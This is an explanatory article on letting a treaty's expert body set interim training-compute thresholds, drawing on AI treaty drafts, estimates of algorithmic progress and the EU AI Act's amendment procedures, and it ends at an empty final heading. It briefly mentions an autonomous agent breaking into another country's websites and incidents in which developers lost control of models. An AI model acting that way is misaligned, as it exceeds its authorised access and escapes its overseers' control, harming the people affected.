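# Interim compute threshold values set by a treaty's technical body

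## What an interim threshold value is

An interim threshold value is a number that a treaty's expert body sets on its own authority. It binds member states immediately and lasts until it expires or their governments confirm, replace or end it. The idea is part of the debate over a possible treaty on advanced artificial intelligence. Such a treaty would probably attach bans and duties to the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The amount that matters changes faster than governments usually meet, so someone has to update the threshold between meetings. Experts could do this quickly, but states rarely accept obligations they have not agreed to themselves.

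### What the number measures

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. The adjusting is plain arithmetic, repeated an enormous number of times. One basic step of it is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole training run measures the run's size. (Chip makers use the near-identical FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed. Thresholds concern the total.)

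Drafters write compute totals as powers of ten because the numbers are too large to picture. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform them, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under twelve days. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so figures that look alike on the page can be far apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models fall below 10^25, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but well above 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute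 (MIRI) in the United States, would ban new training runs.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty, presumption or ban applies. Drafters often set two. In the MIRI proposal, states would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unregulated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a full draft treaty, written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture. It also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but starts regulation at 10^21.

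The drafters are worried about what a model can do, and they use computation as a stand-in for that capability. A developer knows the size of a planned run before the model exists, whereas testers can examine capabilities only once there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check computation, at least in principle. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can locate and monitor. Computation tracks capability to a degree, because developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more chips.

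A compute threshold does not limit the other driver of progress, which is better methods. As methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. Miotti acknowledges this weakness in the treaty text, which describes the thresholds as "imperfect proxies" that states will update over time. Scher and colleagues choose a low number because of a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The figure in the treaty would therefore be a cautious guess when signed and would become more outdated each month. Given this, it is a little odd that the 2023 and 2025 proposals set the ban at exactly the same level.

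Miotti's text defines a FLOP as a single-precision operation, one on numbers stored in 32 bits. Developers commonly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and on a literal reading those operations would not count. A treaty of this kind therefore needs somebody to update the rule for counting operations as well as the threshold value.

### Who decides in a treaty

Most large regulatory treaties divide the work among similar organs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, on which Miotti partly drew, is a good example. The conference of the parties, the meeting of all member states, is the highest organ and takes the treaty's political decisions. Under the Convention, it holds one regular session a year. An executive council, a smaller group of member states, supervises the treaty's operation between sessions. The Convention's council has 41 members, and the conference elects them and oversees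 their work.

A director-general runs the secretariat, which consists of the permanent staff. Under the Convention, the conference appoints the director-general on the council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. Staff answer to the director-general and may not take instructions from any government. A separate scientific committee, in this case an advisory board of 25 specialists serving in a personal capacity, advises the director-general, who chooses its members from candidates nominated by governments.

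"Technical body" here means whichever expert organ might hold the power to set the threshold value, either the secretariat or the committee. In a treaty built like the Convention, both are subordinate and can create obligations for states only if the states have agreed to this in the treaty.

The two AI drafts fit this pattern loosely. Miotti's draft provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban threshold, but a separate article makes a future international agency "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The draft has no rule for what happens if the agency lowers the ban threshold and the conference later disagrees. The agency also would not exist when the treaty entered into force, because states would only promise to negotiate its creation in good faith.

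Scher and colleagues propose starting with the most powerful states instead of universal membership. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the executive council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. They argue that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties are needed to modify it. This is an alternative to giving experts the power to set interim values, which would be much less useful if two governments could change the threshold within days. But each government would presumably have to agree, and a change could easily favour one of them. The institute's accompanying treaty text also has a thirty-day rule for changes to the thresholds, so its drafters do not seem to have relied on quick agreement between the two governments alone.

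### How it differs from its neighbours

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and its conference meets every November. In February the technical body finds that a new training method can produce a model with 3×10^24 FLOP that is as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. It sets an interim value of 3×10^24 FLOP, effective 1 March. From that day, a state that lets a company carry out a run of 5×10^24 FLOP breaches the treaty, even though no government has voted on the new value. In November the conference can confirm the value, choose another, or end it. If the delegates cannot agree, the value expires on a date fixed in the treaty and the threshold goes back to 10^25 FLOP.

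If the body could only give advice, it would publish the same finding in February, but the run of 5×10^24 would remain lawful until governments acted. Scientific bodies under treaties mostly work this way. A national regulator might still copy the figure into its own rules within the week, but a government that ignored the advice would break no obligation.

Under a non-objection procedure, the body or the council would circulate the figure of 3×10^24, which would take effect unless enough members objected by a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strict version for technical changes to its annexes. Once the executive council recommends a change, it counts as approved unless a member state objects within 90 days. Governments can therefore stop a measure before it binds them, whereas an interim value is already in force when they get their say. The difference matters because, on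 the idealised arithmetic above, a developer with ten thousand chips could finish seven runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, within 90 days.

A formula in the treaty would remove the need for experts to decide each new threshold. For example, the threshold might halve every January, so that 10^25 became 5×10^24 after one year and 2.5×10^24 after two. The advantage is that states would consent to the whole schedule when they joined. But the drafters would have to guess the pace of progress years ahead, and if a breakthrough came in February, the threshold would not change until the following January. They could instead tie the formula to a measured index of algorithmic progress, but then whoever compiled the index would in practice be setting the threshold, which would bring back the expert discretion the formula was meant to remove.

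An ordinary amendment is the slowest route but secures the firmest consent. The conference adopts a new text, and each state must then ratify it, or formally accept it as binding, often with its parliament's approval. Amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention pass only if no state votes against them, and they enter into force only after every state that voted in favour has ratified. Under that rule, a single vote against would keep the threshold in the invented case at 10^25.

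An interim value would have the same legal force as a treaty amendment but could be set about as quickly as the technical body can issue advice. Its defenders have to justify this combination on the grounds that the value is temporary and changes only one number in the treaty.

### Secretariat or scientific committee

Proposals for a "technical body" tend not to distinguish between two quite different bodies that could set interim values. One is a secretariat, a single hierarchy under a director-general who can sign a decision the day the analysis is ready. Its staff work full time and would already hold the confidential data needed to set the threshold, such as chip declarations and reports from monitored training runs. If the reason for having interim values is speed, these are strong arguments for the secretariat.

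Its weakness is that governments can put pressure on the one person who signs. The director-general depends on them for reappointment and for the budget. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted their first director-general, José Bustani, out of office in 2002, after a campaign by the United States, their largest contributor. A director-general would be unlikely to lower a threshold to just below the size of a training run that a major contributor was known to be planning, unless they were unusually brave or close to retirement.

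A scientific committee is a group of outside experts that decides by vote or consensus. Removing or pressuring one member changes little if the others don't change their position, and a published finding by 20 specialists is harder to dismiss as one official's view. But the members have other jobs, and somebody must convene them, clear them to see confidential data and get them to agree on a text. If the committee works by consensus, one reluctant member can delay a decision indefinitely, so the voting rule may affect the committee's speed more than any other feature.

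The committee's independence also depends on who picks its members. Experts nominated by governments can behave much like delegates, and many of the people who understand frontier AI training work, or used to work, for the companies that do it. The secretariat looks clearly faster, while the committee looks only somewhat more independent. A treaty could also split the job, with the committee making the finding and the director-general issuing the threshold value, though this would add days to the process.

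### Where matters stand in December 2026

No treaty in force contains a compute threshold, and no governments have announced negotiations on one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets out principles but no threshold. The closest thing to an official request is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders signed in September. They asked UN members to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The institution would be able to call a meeting based on capability, but the request gives no compute figure. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

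At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a separate US-China dialogue about AI risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments would still have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, but it would apply to incidents rather than compute. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into the other country's websites. The experts VOA consulted did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive governance. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's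 account described no agreed safety mechanism. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, as its spokesman repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The European Union is pushing hardest for a global AI pact. It renewed its effort through the G7, the G20 and the UN after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 1 December, ministers from several member states called for the launch of a global agreement (*EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, UA.News, citing Politico). EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times (*EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

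No government in these accounts proposes a figure for training computation or a procedure for changing one. The only detailed drafts come from researchers. Any negotiators who took up a compute threshold would soon have to answer the question those drafts raise, which is whether experts may bind states to one number for a limited time, until the states decide.

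## How far a threshold goes out of date between meetings

Published estimates suggest that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three to about sixty each year. A conference that meets every year could probably keep up with a threefold fall by choosing a cautious threshold each time, but it could not keep up with a sixtyfold one. Much of the case for interim values therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

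### How researchers estimate the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most quoted figure, estimating that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how performance depends on computation and date, fitted to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It is now mostly historical, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put great effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

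Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6 times a year. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computation behind AI models. Benchmarks, the standard tests for models, become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F like this:

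C = k log F + b

In the formula C = k ln F + b, C is capability, F is computation, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises, the same capability takes less computation. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

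The weak point is k, which researchers can measure only by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. Enough public data existed for just three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 gives a rate of 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and his co-authors could not explain the gap. Their full range is 1 to 50. A rate of 1 would mean no progress, which hardly anyone believes, so the range reflects how little data there is.

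*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the MIRI team that drafted the treaty with the 10^24 ban, gives the highest figures. For each level of capability, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that weights the levels by the author's judgment falls by a factor of about 60. For the following year, he expected a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

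Rates fitted to only a few models are noisy. One level had two qualifying models, five weeks apart, and gave a rate of 2× per year, while another gave almost 30,000×. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and still got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter forecast that the compute needed for one recent level would fall from 3.8×10^24 to about 3×10^23 FLOP in a year, or nearly thirteenfold, so the two hardly disagreed about the rate. They also agreed that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

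### Which rate matters for a treaty

Some of the gap between 6 and 60 comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figures are for catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The 6 is for progress among the leading models. Catch-up tends to be faster because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the output of the first model to reach it. A threshold that marks a fixed capability goes out of date at the catch-up rate, so a treaty body should probably give the higher figures more weight than a forecaster of frontier AI would.

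But that rate comes from a world without a treaty. If governments banned the largest runs, developers of smaller models would have no new frontier models to learn from, though they could still learn from existing ones. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, which would slow the drift directly if it worked. A treaty that limited only computation might speed up the drift, since developers who couldn't buy larger runs would have a strong reason to look for more efficient ones.

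Recent estimates still disagree. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that estimates still differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on frontier models. The estimates that do agree are less independent than they look, because Ho led both statistical papers and MIRI took its computation figures from Epoch AI's database.

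### The arithmetic

Suppose a capability that worries the parties takes 10^25 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the same capability will take 10^25 / g^t FLOP after t years.

| Rate of progress | After 30 days | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 9.1×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 3.7×10^23 |
| 6× a year | 8.6×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^22 |
| 16× a year | 8.0×10^24 | 6.3×10^23 | 2.4×10^21 |

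If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 a year, it falls by a factor of 1.09, 1.16 or 1.26 in thirty days and by 27, 216 or about 4,100 in three years. A cluster of ten thousand chips that needed just under twelve days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP could, three years later, match the result in about ten hours at the slowest rate and four minutes at the fastest. At the fastest rate, a single chip could, on paper, match it in four weeks.

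If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would last only about 25 months before developers could lawfully reach the capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The delay would be about 15 months if the factor were 6 and 10 months if it were 16.

The uncertainty about the rate of progress also compounds. A conference that wanted to set next year's number in advance would have to choose between 3.3×10^24 and 6.3×10^23, which are about five times apart. If it met every three years, the two values would be about 150 times apart, and no government would sign a number from that range without a way to correct it. An interim power is therefore close to necessary if the conference meets every three years. If it meets every year and progress is near the slow end, the power is merely convenient.

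Lowering the threshold eventually stops working. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two stages. First, dangerous training fits under the threshold on monitored clusters, so the threshold has to come down. Later, such training fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for it, limits on computation would probably be unworkable at any value.

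### Drift and sudden jumps

A month of drift is too small to detect. Epoch AI's estimates of a model's training computation from its benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and drift at a factor of 6 a year takes more than five months to add up to that much. An emergency power that lasts a few weeks (a later section discusses a thirty-day limit) is therefore no use against drift. It makes sense only for a sudden jump, such as a new training method that cuts the required computation severalfold.

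Such jumps have happened. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces past gains to their sources by rerunning old and new designs at small scale. The switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from one correction to the balance between model size and training data. Long periods of small refinements separated these jumps. As Ho points out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, so the exact share is uncertain.

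Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are a more recent case. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the early gain was equivalent to roughly 10 times as much training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. At a rate of 6 times a year, a gain of that size would otherwise take fifteen months. If a comparable method appeared in February, three months after an annual conference, the capability that had taken 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24, and the ten thousand chips could finish a run in 28 hours. The threshold would then be ten times too high until the next conference, nine months later.

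It is less clear that a technical body would notice faster progress in time. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale as an alarm on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the alarm took two to three months to detect it. When the pace had not changed, it still went off 38% of the time on average. On real data, the method shows that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for an alarm. A body that relied on public benchmarks would miss a jump or detect it only after a short emergency measure would have expired.

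The technical body would need direct evidence about the method, from a developer's report or its own experiment. Small experiments can understate or overstate a method's benefit. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16, so a test at the smaller scale would have understated it. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

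The body therefore needs different powers for drift and for jumps. For drift, it can follow a schedule, publish its method and take months to set a value, which then has to last until the next conference. For a jump, it has to act within days on a specific finding that may turn out to be wrong, which is a good reason to limit how long the measure lasts. A single procedure for both would probably be too slow for jumps or too loose for drift.

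A threshold could drift out of date faster if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. Tadepalli models this feedback with the amount of computation and the number of human researchers held fixed, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of his simulations. He leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computation for training and experiments would slow progress, and Ho thinks such shortages make this runaway acceleration less likely. Still, the possibility of faster drift is one more argument against writing a fixed rate into the treaty.

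### The opposite error

Training compute for the largest language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model above that threshold was exceptional when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but now it can be fairly ordinary.

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more. It believes another 22 fall below that level but cannot rule them out. The list dates from mid-2025 and was still the published count in late November 2026, so the true number is almost certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. A higher threshold would not help for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)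 projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The technical body could receive good evidence both for lowering the threshold and for raising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. MIRI wants a ban at 10^24. These positions are compatible if the thresholds have different purposes. A threshold meant to put extra duties on the few most advanced models should rise with budgets, while one meant to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability should fall with algorithmic progress. If a treaty did not state the aim, the body could move the number in either direction and defend the result. Growing budgets are less of a problem for bans, since a ban that works stops growth above it, but more and more training runs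 would fall into the reporting and approval tiers below the ban.

### What no new number can fix

A model also uses computation each time somebody runs it after training, and it can often do better by using more. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's training threshold nor the 10^26 reporting line in a since-revoked US executive order counts this computation. This gap is growing, and a lower training threshold would not address it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw computing capacity.

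Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, causes a different problem because the small model's FLOP total normally leaves out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. A treaty could require developers to add the teacher's total, but then a small model trained on the output of a very large published one would count as very large too, and its developer might not know how much computation the teacher had taken.

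Counting disputes other than the one over 16-bit operations are smaller but would come up constantly. One is over what counts as a single model. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one entry because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. Inflection-2.5 shows how close to a threshold some cases can be. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's computation, which is 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4 and below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI still lists it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that the company had reported at that figure. A better counting rule would settle such cases, and the body may need power over the rule as much as over the threshold.

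Even if computation were counted perfectly, the same amount would not give every developer the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers of non-reasoning models differ by up to 61 times in the computation they need for the same result. A threshold strict enough for the most efficient company would be far too strict for the least efficient. A threshold can also miss specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

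### What the technical body would know

Most governments now have roughly the same information as the public. Epoch AI labels only 9 of its 33 entries high-precision, and the notes to its wider database allow for errors of 3, 10 or 30 times, depending on how much a developer has disclosed. A technical body with reporting powers would have the actual totals, including for models that companies had not released. It could also ask for the data that outside researchers lack most. Developers' records of same-recipe models at several sizes would let it estimate k precisely. Their records of post-training computation would also help, because Ho says the lack of such data currently makes it impossible to work out a reliable trend.

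The body would know much less about small runs. The "Secret Sauce" study finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, in smaller and cheaper models, and this is where catch-up happens. Runs below MIRI's 10^22 threshold could be the most informative, but they would go unreported. Developers would also have good commercial reasons to hide a new method for as long as the treaty allowed.

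The records also would not show which capability to track. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score achievable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of them, a ceiling fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the ceiling kept rising. The technical body would lower the threshold if it followed the mathematics results, but might leave it unchanged if it followed the four stable benchmarks.

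## How the European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and since August 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to change that number without a new law. The Commission has not yet used this power, although governments and experts have been asking it to since at least July 2025. Treaty drafters can compare this procedure with a technical body's power to set interim values, and the Commission's record gives them some evidence on whether having the power to update a threshold leads to updates.

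### What the threshold triggers

The European Commission's online text of the AI Act includes the July 2026 amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and paragraph 2 of its *Article 51* still contains the original figure of 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* describe a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their products. They describe systemic risks as those that come with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU's market and society.

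Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider (the company that offers the model) then has to tell the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it "becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start before training has finished, or even begun.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers in the systemic-risk class must also test their models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since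 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The EU's threshold doesn't ban anything. If it is too low, some companies do extra safety work, and if it is too high, some models get less scrutiny. A mistake in a treaty ban's threshold would be more serious, because it would stop a lawful project or permit a dangerous one. The EU's experience is therefore a better guide to how a threshold procedure works than to how much governments would fight over a ban.

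When a provider notifies the Commission, it can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument has to be about the particular model, so showing that the 10^25 figure is out of date would probably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

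The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

Designation is the Act's quickest tool for responding to algorithmic progress. If a new method let a developer use 3×10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25, the Commission could designate that one model without changing the general threshold, and the European Parliament and member states would have no period to object. But someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it, and by then it has already been trained. That may be tolerable when the consequence is a set of safety duties, but it would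 defeat the purpose of a treaty that bans training runs before they start.

### The procedure, step by step

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure with which it can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law.

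These two reasons can conflict, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computation is a reason to raise it. The Act's wording tends to favour raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, whose training runs have grown far past 10^25. But the Act does not rule out a lower number, and a Commission worried about efficient small models could presumably defend one.

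Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the rest of the procedure. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state, but the experts have no vote. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies the Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers. Each institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force only if neither objects. It can do so before the period ends if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

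Under the EU's founding treaty, the Parliament can block an act only by a majority of all its members, including absent ones. The Council needs a qualified majority, which here means at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. One government therefore cannot stop a new threshold alone, whereas a single objection is enough under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes.

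Parliament and the Council also control the Commission's power to change the threshold. The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the end. It then renews automatically for another five years unless either institution opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation prevents future acts but does not affect those already in force, so Parliament could not use it to remove a new threshold once the objection period had passed.

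If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March, it would normally bind from 1 June, or from 1 September if the European Parliament or the Council asked for more time. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 1.6 over three months and 2.4 over six. A conference of the parties could tolerate that change, but a sudden tenfold drop would be more serious, because a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish more than seventy runs of 10^24 FLOP in three months. Drafting and consultation before adoption would add to the delay.

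The Digital Omnibus changed three paragraphs of Article 97. It added two delegated powers and gave them their own five-year period from 27 July 2026, but did not change the conditions for amending the compute threshold.

### What the legislature has to keep

The Commission's power to change the threshold is based on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Article 290 allows a law to let the Commission change the law's non-essential elements, as long as the law defines the aim, content, scope and duration of that power. Only the Parliament and Council, acting together as the legislature, can change the essential elements.

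The founding treaty does not list which rules are essential, but in a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the Court of Justice held that rules are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature. In the AI Act, the legislature made those choices when it created the class of models with systemic risk, wrote the duties for that class, and picked computation as the test, and it left the threshold's value to the Commission.

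The Commission could move the threshold to 10^26 without much legal doubt. A threshold of 10^27 would be more doubtful, because no publicly known model has been trained with that much computation, and a court might see the change as a way of repealing the rules without a vote. The Commission could not turn the duties on models above the threshold into a ban.

Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this division, with states agreeing on the ban and experts updating the number. But the argument that the number is non-essential is weaker for a ban. The EU's number determines which companies have extra duties, while under a treaty like the ones MIRI and Miotti propose, it would determine who may train a model at all. That would be highly political for a country with one leading AI company. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that even the EU's category of systemic risk is flexible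 and uncertain, and that the Act builds this uncertainty into law instead of resolving it. If he is right, changing the number also partly defines the category, which makes it harder to separate technical updates from political choices than Article 290 implies.

### The urgency procedure

A threshold set by delegated act under Article 51(3) is not an interim value. It binds nobody until the objection period ends. It comes from the Commission, a political executive whose members are nominated by governments and approved by the Parliament, rather than from a body of experts. It also has no expiry date. The five-year limit applies to the Commission's power to adopt such acts, so a threshold adopted in 2027 would stay in force until amended.

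Some other EU laws have an urgency procedure that comes closer to an interim measure. It lets a delegated act enter into force without delay, but the Commission must explain to the Parliament and Council why it could not wait. If either objects within the usual period, the Commission must repeal the act. The EU's 2011 food labelling law allows this for the list of allergens that labels must show, when a new health risk to consumers makes a change urgent. The 2021 regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses allows it for removing a destination from the EU's general export licences.

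| | Delegated act on the AI Act threshold | Act under an urgency procedure | Interim value in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The Commission | The Commission | The technical body |
| When it binds | After three to six months, or sooner if Parliament and Council both agree | At once | At once |
| Who can stop it | Parliament or Council, before it binds | Parliament or Council, after it binds | The conference, after it binds |
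| If nobody reacts | It enters into force and stays | It stays in force | It expires |

The urgency procedure shows that a legislature can accept a change taking effect before it is consulted, at least on narrow subjects and for stated reasons. In both examples, waiting would expose people to the danger that the change is meant to prevent. The same would be true after a sudden jump in training efficiency, but not after gradual gains.

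The urgency procedure and an interim value differ most in the last row of the table. If the Parliament and Council are divided or busy, an urgent act stays in force because an objection needs a large majority, whereas an interim value lapses. The automatic lapse makes an interim value easier for states to accept, but a few governments could bring back an outdated threshold by preventing agreement until the expiry date.

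The AI Act has no urgency procedure for changing the compute threshold, and the Parliament and Council did not add one when they reopened Article 97 in July 2026. Perhaps nobody proposed it. Most of the pressure was to raise the threshold, which would reduce duties and is rarely urgent.

### The Scientific Panel

The Act has an expert body, the Scientific Panel, but it can't set the threshold. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Their fields include the measurement of computation, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. According to the Commission, they serve in a personal capacity and file declarations of interest, and no more than three can be nationals of the same country.

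The scientific panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The panel also advises on how to classify and evaluate models, so it could recommend a new threshold. The Commission does not have to consult the panel before changing the number, because Article 97 only requires it to consult experts designated by member states, who are a separate group.

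So far the panel has mostly dealt with matters other than the compute threshold. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and about AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers the meeting of 23 November, the first at which members met in person. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the work it needed scientific help with. The members then discussed their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The news item does not mention the compute threshold, but it is short and members could propose their own topics, so the threshold may well have come up.

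The panel's short history gives mixed evidence about whether scientists would be quick enough to set interim values. The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025, and the appointments came almost a year later, 22 months after the Act entered into force. But the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of the October meeting. A treaty body would probably also be slow to set up, then fairly quick on a subject that everyone already regarded as urgent.

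### The record since 2025

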